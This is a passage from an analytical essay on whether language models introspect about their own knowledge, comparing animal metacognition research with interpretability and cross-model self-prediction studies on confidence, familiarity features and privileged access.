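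Response competition also makes a prediction that failed. In one common experiment, researchers hide food in one of several tubes, and the animal can look inside before choosing. If a strong urge to choose stops animals from looking, they should look less when the food is more attractive, but apes and macaques didn't. Apes looked more often when the food was better, even if they had already seen where it was. This evidence isn't decisive, though, because looking at good food may be pleasant in itself.

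In 2009, Hampton considered introspection the most likely explanation for his monkeys' choices, but only tentatively, because he had reached it by ruling out a limited list of alternatives. In *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (2019), he concluded that some monkey metacognition appears to depend on introspection of private mental states. The evidence was much weaker for capuchin monkeys, pigeons and dogs.

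Hampton calls information "private" when the animal has it and an observer lacks it. A person has to search their own memory to tell whether they can name B. F. Skinner's first book. But a psychologist can tell from general expertise that they could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, and a friend could judge this just as well. Both judgements help people decide what to do, but only the memory search uses private information. A language model that declines a question because the name in it is rare in all published text would resemble the psychologist.

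### Monitoring without a concept of knowledge

None of these controls rules out Carruthers' explanation, because a feeling of anxiety is private too. The psychologist Josef Perner attributes the difficulty to the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. An uncertain animal will behave differently from a confident one, whether or not it knows that it is uncertain.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that metacognition doesn't require this further knowledge. In her account of procedural metacognition, feelings of knowing or uncertainty help an animal control its thinking, even if the animal has no concept of knowledge or belief. Carruthers and Perner have in mind declarative metacognition, which requires an animal to represent its knowledge as knowledge. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should be called metacognition.

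Some evidence suggests that monitoring is a separate process in monkeys. Damaging or disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex can impair monkeys' judgements about their memory or perception differently from the memory or perception itself. A distracting second task also impairs judgements about a decision more than the decision itself. In one experiment that Hampton describes, monkeys were more confident about high-contrast images than low-contrast ones, although contrast didn't affect their accuracy. Confidence must therefore draw on partly different information from the choice itself.

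These results fit Proust's view well, but they don't refute Carruthers, because a separate process that estimates risk could fail independently of memory, and high contrast could distort its estimates. The results do show that a process can count as monitoring even if it is inaccurate or relies on indirect cues. People also rely on such cues when they judge what they know. It would be unfair to deny that a language model monitors itself simply because its familiarity signal is sometimes wrong in the same way.

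### Learning to report confidence from other people

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes and colleagues proposed in 2020 that people learn much of their explicit metacognition from one another. They accept that other animals monitor their own thinking to some degree, but suggest that people learn from others how to distinguish, interpret and communicate states of confidence.

If this is right, borrowed words are no reason to dismiss a report. A child who says "I'm not sure" learned the phrase from other people, but it can still describe the child's own state if the child has learned to use it when that state occurs. Adults can help with this because they can see the child hesitate or get the answer wrong, and can correct a child who claimed to be certain.

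Pretraining doesn't give a language model this kind of correction, since it only teaches the model to predict when writers are unsure. Assistant training can provide it if the examples depend on the particular model. Cheang and colleagues, for example, trained Llama to decline questions that it had got wrong. Under the cultural proposal, such training would resemble the way people learn to report confidence. But it could also teach a model which kinds of question to decline without teaching it to consult any internal signal, so knowing where a model learned to express uncertainty does very little to settle whether it introspects.

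### Definitions for AI systems

The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish offer the most liberal definition, because they wanted one that could apply to animals and machines as well as people. They say a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour at the time. The system doesn't have to say anything or be conscious.

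Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They wrote "internal" rather than "mental" to avoid implying consciousness. They also drop the traditional idea that people have immediate and specially secure access to their own minds. On some accounts of human introspection, people understand themselves partly by the same methods they use to understand others.

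Their example was a Gemini model that inferred its own temperature from its output. It correctly judged the temperature to be low after writing "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", and high after writing a much stranger sentence. The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the model's conclusion, so the causal link in the definition was present.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report that they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process must give information about an AI's internal states more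 reliably than an outsider without special knowledge of the situation could get it with the same amount of computation or less.

They tested the temperature example on four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A model also judged its own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence. The effect of the word "crazy" is more convincing evidence than this comparison, because accuracy was no better than chance whether models judged themselves or each other, which left little room for any advantage to appear.

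*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, but an outsider who reads only its input and output can't do so reliably. The researchers had four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score. They computed the score from the models' activations without revealing how, so the transcript gave no clue about what to change. The models showed no reliable control over the score. This test is much harder than reporting confidence, but the result suggests that earlier signs of self-control in models may have depended on clues in the text.

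Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, combines several of these requirements in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state.

| Criterion | What it requires | A description that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
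| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description | A model calls itself a transformer because training taught it to |
| Internality | The state's influence doesn't pass through the model's own output | A model infers from its strange earlier replies that a user has tricked it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't merely turn the state into words | Researchers stimulate neurons for "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with that word |

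Lindsey tested the criteria by adding a pattern of activity for some concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In successful cases, it reported an injection before writing anything that could reveal the concept. Answering "yes" also requires more than an urge to say the concept's name. This is indirect evidence for metacognitive representation, a criterion Lindsey acknowledges he didn't demonstrate directly.

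Lindsey also distinguishes introspection from self-knowledge more generally. Some researchers define introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that don't follow from its training data. Lindsey would reserve the word for access to internal states, and would call a model's ability to predict its own behaviour self-modelling. The distinction matters for P(IK) because whether a model would get a question right is a fact about the model, but not a state it is in at that moment.

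### Applying the definitions to the three signals

These definitions break down into seven requirements. Kammerer and Frankish's definition includes the first two in the table below. Comșa and Shanahan's consists of accuracy and grounding, and Lindsey's adds internality and metacognitive representation to those two. Song and colleagues' definition relies on privileged access.

| Requirement | Output probabilities | Familiarity features | Stored confidence |
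|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the model's own current state | Not shown | Disputed | Plausible |
| Guides behaviour | Suggestive evidence | Yes, for refusals | Predicts later decisions, cause untested |
| Accuracy of the report | Poor for verbal ratings | Mixed | Moderate |
| Grounding | Untested | Yes for refusals, weak for direct answers | Yes |
| Internality | Untested | Yes for refusals | Doubtful |
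| Metacognitive representation | Fails without a further signal | Disputed | Plausible, not shown |
| Privileged access | Not shown so far | Not shown so far | Not shown so far |

Output probabilities have the weakest claim to count as introspection. A 95% probability for "Basketball" is a state of the model, but it isn't a representation of that state. It is a readiness to produce a word, much like the stimulated impulse to write "love". For the model to introspect, something else in the network would have to register how concentrated the probabilities are. The abstention experiments suggest that confidence affects whether models answer, but competition between the options could explain much of this effect.

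A probability isn't a self-report either, so the definitions that require a self-report can only apply to the confidence ratings the model writes. Those ratings matched the probabilities poorly on individual questions, and no experiment above changed only the probabilities to test whether the ratings would change too.

A model could get around this by answering a question many times and reporting how often its answers agreed. Comșa and Shanahan discuss such a method and would accept the report as introspective. Under Song and colleagues' definition, it would not count as introspection, because an outsider could sample and compare the same answers with the same amount of computation.

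Suppose instead that a model could state its semantic confidence immediately, while an outsider needed 50 samples to estimate it equally well. The model would seem to have privileged access. But an outsider with access to the activations might get the same figure from a probe, which takes very little computation to run once trained. Whether the model counts as introspecting would then depend on whether the computation used to train the probe is included. The definition doesn't settle this, and it makes introspection depend partly on which tools outsiders have.

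Familiarity features better meet the grounding requirement. In Gemma 2 2B, refusals fell sharply after researchers removed the direction for unknown names. The features act before the model has written any of its answer, so their influence on a refusal is internal. A refusal such as "I can find no record of him" satisfies Comșa and Shanahan's definition if it is accurate and counts as a description of what the model has stored. The evidence from direct questions is weaker, because changing the features barely shifted Gemma's answer when researchers asked whether it knew a name.

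Accuracy is a more serious problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but credited him with a paper he hadn't written. The familiarity features indicate fairly accurately that the model has stored something about a name, but they are a poor guide to whether it can answer the question.

The features may not meet Kammerer and Frankish's definition for a different reason, because it requires them to represent a current mental state. They help control refusals, as the definition also requires, but what a network has stored in its weights is a lasting fact about the network and may not be such a state. A person who knows the capital of France, for example, still knows it while asleep. The features might count if they represented an ongoing attempt at recall.

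Stored confidence is the strongest candidate for metacognitive representation. In Gemma 3 27B, the confidence that researchers transplanted between trials existed before the model reached the request for a rating, so producing the rating didn't create it. The transplant also establishes grounding, since it shows that the rating causally depends on the stored confidence. Whether the rating is accurate depends on what it is supposed to describe, because stored confidence seems to track the model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

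Internality is doubtful, though, because the researchers gave Gemma its earlier answers as text, and the evaluation depended on reading them. Another reader could judge the same question and answer, so the rating might be a judgement of the text rather than of the model's own state. Steering at the position where the model chose the first word of its answer had no effect on the rating, so this test gave no evidence that the rating drew on the state that had produced the answer.

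One of Lindsey's experiments shows how to test this. He forced Claude Opus 4.1 to respond to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that it was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced word, it was more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting the concept after the word didn't have this effect, so the model had used information from before the word appeared.

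Researchers could similarly insert an answer into a conversation, raise or lower the model's confidence in that answer at positions before the insertion, and check whether the later rating rises or falls accordingly. If it does, the rating depends on more than the text of the answer.

None of the steering or transplant experiments establishes privileged access, because none of them tests whether another model can predict the same thing equally well.

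### Whether detecting one's own recall is already self-monitoring

Lindsey doesn't regard the entity circuit as introspective. The mechanism that detects whether a name is familiar to Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the named entity. He takes this as an example of how a model can answer questions about its knowledge with a dedicated self-modelling circuit, without introspecting on its activations.

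The experiments largely support this description. A detector that responds to the name, regardless of whether the model has found the right paper, would produce the Karpathy error. The Gemma 2 results also support it, because changing the familiarity features affects how much later attention heads draw on the name. The features therefore influence retrieval and can't simply reflect its result.

One can reply that detecting whether one has a memory is self-monitoring, whatever the mechanism. Robert Long, for example, has argued that language models already have a rudimentary form of introspection because they can model their own uncertainty. Animal research offers a closer parallel. Hampton describes three ways in which a monkey might assess its memory introspectively. In the simplest, a "memory flag" indicates that a memory is present, and the monkey uses the flag to decide whether to take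 a memory test, without becoming aware of what the memory contains. A known-entity feature could serve the same function in a language model.

Separateness alone is therefore a weak reason to deny introspection. A monitor usually has to be separate from what it monitors, and evidence that monkeys judge their memory with a partly distinct process has strengthened the case that they are metacognitive. A better reason to deny introspection is that the entity detector may not respond to recall at all. It could respond to the name itself, having learned during training which names usually come with stored facts. Its output would be useful information about the model's memory, but it would be more like the psychologist's confidence about the child's question than like a search for the title of Skinner's book.

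Hampton's trials with no image, which removed the memory but kept the rest of the procedure, suggest how to decide between these possibilities. Researchers could edit a model's weights so that it no longer recalls which sport Michael Jordan played but still recognizes his name. If the "known answer" features then became less active and the model declined to answer, the detector would be responding to recall. If the features stayed active and the model invented a sport, Lindsey's description would be right. Familiarity signals perform poorly on errors about well-known subjects, which makes the second outcome more likely.

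Critics have raised a similar objection to Lindsey's own positive results. They argue that a model might notice an injected concept through generic anomaly detection, and they want evidence of a distinct second-order process. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that anomaly detection can itself count as introspection. They consider a report of an internal change introspective if it is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer.

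They tested this by injecting a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or at none, and asking the model where the change was. Three open models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for guessing, although the researchers chose concepts that the models located well. A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. Resetting the middle-layer heads to their normal activity suppressed the reports even when the later heads still carried the location.

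Information about the change was not enough to produce a report, which is evidence against the model translating that information directly into a report. This result doesn't show that the model represents the change as a change within itself, because the middle-layer heads could only be setting a threshold for giving any answer other than "none". The same kind of experiment could test whether a model that has detected an unfamiliar name needs a separate process to report its ignorance.

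If we accept this reply, we have less reason to exclude the entity circuit merely because it is a specialised detector. The two mechanisms still differ in what they detect. An injected concept is a change in the model's current activations, whereas familiarity with a name mostly reflects information stored in its weights during training. Lindsey's definition covers only access to internal states, so a detector for stored knowledge would give a model self-knowledge but not introspection. Under Proust's broader notion of metacognition, using such a detector to decide when to answer could still count as monitoring.

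## Whether a model knows its own knowledge better than another model does

A signal can predict a model's errors without depending on what that particular model knows. Most people could usually predict, without seeing a chat model's activations, that it will get the capital of France right and the birthplace of a minor basketball player wrong. If internal confidence or entity familiarity only tracks how hard or obscure a question is, any well-read outsider could provide the same information.

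*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) illustrates the problem with a story about Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Her friend speaks only English but has a spreadsheet of how often Alice makes mistakes in each language. The friend can recognise the language Alice is speaking by its sound and look up how likely she is to make a mistake, without understanding what she says.

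Researchers tested how much trained confidence estimates rely on the question alone. They fine-tuned models to predict whether answers were right, but replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong option and kept the label for the original answer, so only the question could help predict the label. These models still predicted errors about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but significantly worse than models fine-tuned on the real answers. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) also concludes that the question alone accounts for much of the success of hallucination detectors.

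Researchers can control for difficulty by measuring it and checking whether adding the model's confidence improves predictions of correctness. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with perceptual tasks, where stimulus strength sets the difficulty. In a task about differences in contrast, stimulus strength alone predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.952, and adding the model's confidence raised it to 0.970. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which tested 12 models, adding stated confidence to outside difficulty ratings explained about one percentage point more of the variation in correctness.

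Confidence therefore contains a little more information than rated difficulty. But ratings can miss what makes a question hard for language models in particular. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while the lack of an entry made little difference to human players. Another language model, trained on much the same text, is therefore a stricter comparison than a person for testing whether a model knows its own knowledge best.

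### Letting each model predict both

The usual test trains one model to predict itself and a second model, on the same data, to predict the first. *Looking Inward* (2024) introduced this test for predictions about behaviour. If the first model's predictions are more accurate, it may have privileged access.

It may also just be better at predicting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that differences in training data or design could produce such a gap without any introspection. Each model should therefore predict both. If A→B is the AUROC of model A's predictions about model B, the average self-advantage is

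½ × [(A→A − B→A) + (B→B − A→B)].

If A is a better predictor in general, A→A and A→B rise equally, so the advantage cancels out. If B's errors are easy for every model to predict, that effect cancels out too.

The P(IK) experiments of 2022 included an early version of this test, with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. The researchers trained each model to predict its own success and the other's. Both models predicted the first model's success with an AUROC of 0.863. The second model predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 when the first model predicted it. On average, the AUROC was about 0.01 higher for self-prediction.

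In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the test on two much larger chat models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and another model graded the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples to predict its own success or the other model's. They did this once with only the question in the prompt and once with both the question and the full answer.

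| Predictor → target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama → Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen → Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama → Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

Accuracy, which the researchers emphasise, is a poor measure when the predictor sees only the question. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so a predictor that always predicted success would do about as well as any of these. The AUROC is more informative and gives an average self-advantage of about 0.01, as in 2022.

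When the predictor also sees the answer, the average self-advantage is about −0.02. Knowledge of the subject apparently helps the predictor more than having written the answer. Qwen judged the correctness of Llama's answers much more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly.

Fine-tuning might have hidden private knowledge the models originally had, so the team also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five. Its AUROC was 0.844 for Mistral-7B, whereas Mistral-7B scored only 0.633 on itself. Qwen3-8B's lowest AUROC, 0.794, was on its own answers.

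Other models' results helped Qwen3-8B predict even its own success. Its AUROC was 0.835 after training on only its own results, and 0.867 after training on results from eight models, including itself. The second training set was about eight times as large, which may explain the improvement. But the improvement still shows that models' errors are similar enough for one model's results to help predict another's.

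Earlier studies had similar results. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) compared the stated confidence of models such as GPT-4 with probabilities from a different and often weaker model. The other model's probabilities predicted errors better on 9 of 12 datasets. The second comparison wasn't a fair test of privileged access, though, because it used one model's stated confidence and another's probabilities.

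### Ten questions and two models

These results could mean that models have no private knowledge of their own success, or that the tests were unlikely to detect such knowledge. Suppose models A and B each answer ten questions. Both get the first six right and the next two wrong. Only A gets question 9 right, and only B gets question 10 right.

One possible signal tracks difficulty, meaning how many of the two models answer a question correctly. Each of the other two perfectly tracks what one of the models knows.

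| Questions | A | B | Difficulty signal | A's self-signal | B's self-signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Right | Right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 7–8 | Wrong | Wrong | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| AUROC for A's success, all ten | | | 0.98 | 1 | 0.76 |
| AUROC for A's success, 9 and 10 only | | | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Over all ten questions, A's perfect self-knowledge outperforms the difficulty signal by only 0.02. The two signals differ only on questions 9 and 10, so including the other eight shrinks the difference. A study that found a self-advantage of 0.01 on a random sample might therefore have missed real private knowledge.

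B's self-signal contains nothing about A, but it predicts A's success fairly well over all ten questions because the two models usually succeed and fail together. On questions 9 and 10, it predicts the opposite of A's actual result.

### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Pairs of these models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

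The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations at the end of the question. A self-probe used the model's own activations, and an external probe used another model's activations for the same question. On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe did somewhat better than external probes on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best external source for predicting whether the other models would answer correctly, so they were probably more informative about correctness in general, not just about Gemma's own.

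The team then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because an external probe could then have learned to predict whether its own model was right and reverse the answer. Self-probes now did better than external probes on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they still had no advantage on maths problems.

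This is good evidence that activations contain some information about what a particular model has retained, but very little. In a version that added the larger Qwen3-32B as an external source, the three original models' self-probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on factual questions. The researchers also report each lead as a percentage of the gap between the external score and a perfect score. The lead of 0.034 closed 6.8% of that gap, which implies a self-probe score of about 0.53 and an external score of about 0.50. By the same calculation, the self-probes' AUROCs were between about 0.50 and 0.57, so most of them could barely predict which of the disputed questions their own model would get right.

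The way the test selects questions may also explain part of the lead. If an external probe picks up its own model's chances of success, that signal will make its predictions less accurate on these questions, as B's self-signal does in the example. A lead produced this way would still show that activations carry information specific to one model, but it would overstate how much the self-probe gains from its own signal.

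Ashuach and colleagues consider another explanation, that disputed questions are harder and so unlike the rest. They argue that this should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the external probes' performance fell more. Their argument doesn't rule out the selection effect, because that effect hurts only external probes.

The difference between facts and maths makes sense if private knowledge consists mainly of what a model can recall. Two models trained on a wide range of text can still retain different facts about minor actors. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on its structure, which is available to any model. The pattern across layers fits this explanation. On factual questions, the self-probes' lead was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the network and then grew. On maths problems, it was never consistently positive.

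The maths result could also be due to the timing of the probes. They read the models' activations before the models started solving the problems step by step, so they would have missed any private signal that appears only during the reasoning.

The researchers also reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns and trained probes on the target model's activations for the list alone. On factual questions, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' improvement over chance. Much of the probes' ability to predict errors therefore seems to come from how familiar the names and concepts are, which the entity features register. But the experiment doesn't distinguish names familiar to this model from names familiar to every model.

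### The same model at different stages of training

Comparing two different models leaves many differences between them uncontrolled. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) compared copies of the same model saved at different points in pretraining, called checkpoints. They did this for Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. For each pair of checkpoints, they built a "knowledge contrast set" of factual questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and the other didn't.

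The question stays the same within each pair, so a signal that tracks only its difficulty should give both checkpoints the same confidence. A signal that follows the model's knowledge should be higher for the checkpoint that gets the answer right. Since exactly one of the two is right, the researchers adjusted the confidences p₁ and p₂ to take this into account:

adjusted p₁ = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)].

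Confidences of 80% and 80% become 50% and 50%, while 90% and 60% become about 86% and 14%.

The table gives results for trivia questions. The last three columns, calculated from the published scores, show how often the checkpoint with the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Questions the model learned to answer and questions it stopped answering correctly get equal weight, so assuming that later checkpoints know more doesn't raise these figures.

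| Source of the confidence | AUROC, all questions | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint's semantic confidence | 0.88–0.90 | 65% | 63% | 68% |
| An early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers, reused for later ones | 0.83–0.85 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| An early checkpoint's probability for the later checkpoints' answers | 0.86–0.88 | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| Estimator trained on the later checkpoints | 0.89–0.90 | 69% | 67% | 69% |

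The reused confidences show the difficulty problem most clearly. They contain no information about the later checkpoints or their answers, yet their AUROC over all questions is above 0.8. They are useless on the contrast sets. An AUROC of 0.8 on an ordinary test is therefore very weak evidence that a signal tracks a model's current knowledge.

Semantic confidence was higher for the right checkpoint in about two thirds of cases, without any training on correct answers. The checkpoints came from pretraining, before any training as an assistant, so the result fits the theory that learning to predict text also trains a model to track what it has retained.

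However, an early checkpoint with no access to the later checkpoints' activations did nearly as well when it evaluated their answers, and slightly better for Marin 8B. The contrast sets control for the question but not for the answer, so a predictor that knows the right answer can tell which checkpoint gave it. The sets therefore test whether confidence changes with knowledge, but not whether a model can judge its own knowledge better than an outsider can.

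Wang and colleagues also tested the general predictor that Xiao and colleagues had built from Qwen3-8B. It matched the trained estimator on Olmo 3 7B but did worse on Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, where it could answer fewer of the questions. They conclude that a fixed outside judge can't keep up with a model that continues to improve. This gives signals from the model itself a practical advantage over a less capable judge, but a stronger judge might still do better.

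Training an estimator on earlier checkpoints had mixed results. In Marin 8B, the estimator gave the right later checkpoint higher confidence only 61% of the time, and it did better when it used the early checkpoint to evaluate the later answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that many estimators fit one checkpoint equally well, but that only some rely on features that follow changes in knowledge. In Olmo 3 7B, an estimator trained 10% of the way through pretraining scored 0.870 on the finished model, close to the 0.885 of one trained on the finished model. But on the early checkpoint, the estimator trained there scored 0.860 and the other only 0.671, so the two must have relied on different features.

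### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

All these tests involve predicting whether a model's answer is right, which depends on the world as well as on the model. Another model can make better predictions by knowing more about the world. A model might have private information about its own state and still predict less accurately, because that information isn't about correctness.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, gives evidence of such information. He had four chat models answer maths and film questions and then judge their own answers. From each model's activations at the end of an answer, before it gave a judgement, he computed the direction that best separated right answers from wrong ones on average. He then tested this direction on the other subject, using only cases where the model had confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed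 a wrong one. The direction ranked the wrong answers higher in all eight tests, which shows that it followed the model's own opinion even though it had been fitted to correctness.

These cases are unusual by design, so they don't show that correctness signals are generally misleading. But they suggest that a test of correctness could miss a signal that accurately reflects the model's own opinion. This fits the earlier evidence that stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is right.

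Tests of how well models predict behaviour avoid this problem, but their results conflict. The models in *Looking Inward* predicted their own behaviour in simple hypothetical situations better than other models trained on the same data, but struggled when the behaviour involved long outputs. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's behaviour, but neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

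*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models measurements of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict what they would do next. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for predictions made by Claude Sonnet 4 from the same records. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour better than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering.

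Even if a model predicts its own answers clearly better than another model does, that wouldn't show that it monitors itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that privileged access is necessary for introspection in a strong sense but not sufficient. A model asked what it would answer could work out the answer and report it. It would predict better than other models because it runs the computation that produces the answer, and it wouldn't need to represent anything about its own state.

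### Monitoring without an advantage

A signal can monitor a system without giving that system an advantage over outsiders. Someone with diabetes may feel shaky when their blood sugar is low, and a cheap meter may measure it more accurately. The feeling still monitors their blood sugar because a change in blood sugar would change the feeling. Whether a signal monitors something depends on what causes the signal, but privileged access depends on how good the alternatives are, so a more accurate meter would remove the person's advantage without changing anything inside them.

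By this standard, internal confidence can reasonably be said to monitor a model's knowledge. It changes as training changes what a checkpoint can answer, although it ranks the two checkpoints wrongly in about a third of cases. On ordinary questions, however, models predict their own correctness no better than capable outsiders do. Song and colleagues' stricter definition of introspection requires an advantage over outsiders, so under that definition these results give no reason to call internal confidence introspection.

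There is less direct evidence about familiarity features. The small private signal appears on factual questions and grows through the middle layers, as one would expect if it reflected recall. The stronger familiarity signals for Polish names after Polish training are also consistent with recall. But none of the cross-prediction studies tested the entity features.

Ferrando and colleagues' method would make this fairly simple to test. Researchers could collect names that Gemma can recall facts about and Llama can't, and the reverse, matched for how often they appear in public text. If each model's known-entity features fire more often on the names that model can recall facts about, the features track more than general fame. If both models' features fire equally on both groups, they mainly track how well known a name is. An outsider could then judge familiarity just as well, and there would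 be much less reason to think the features are about the model itself.
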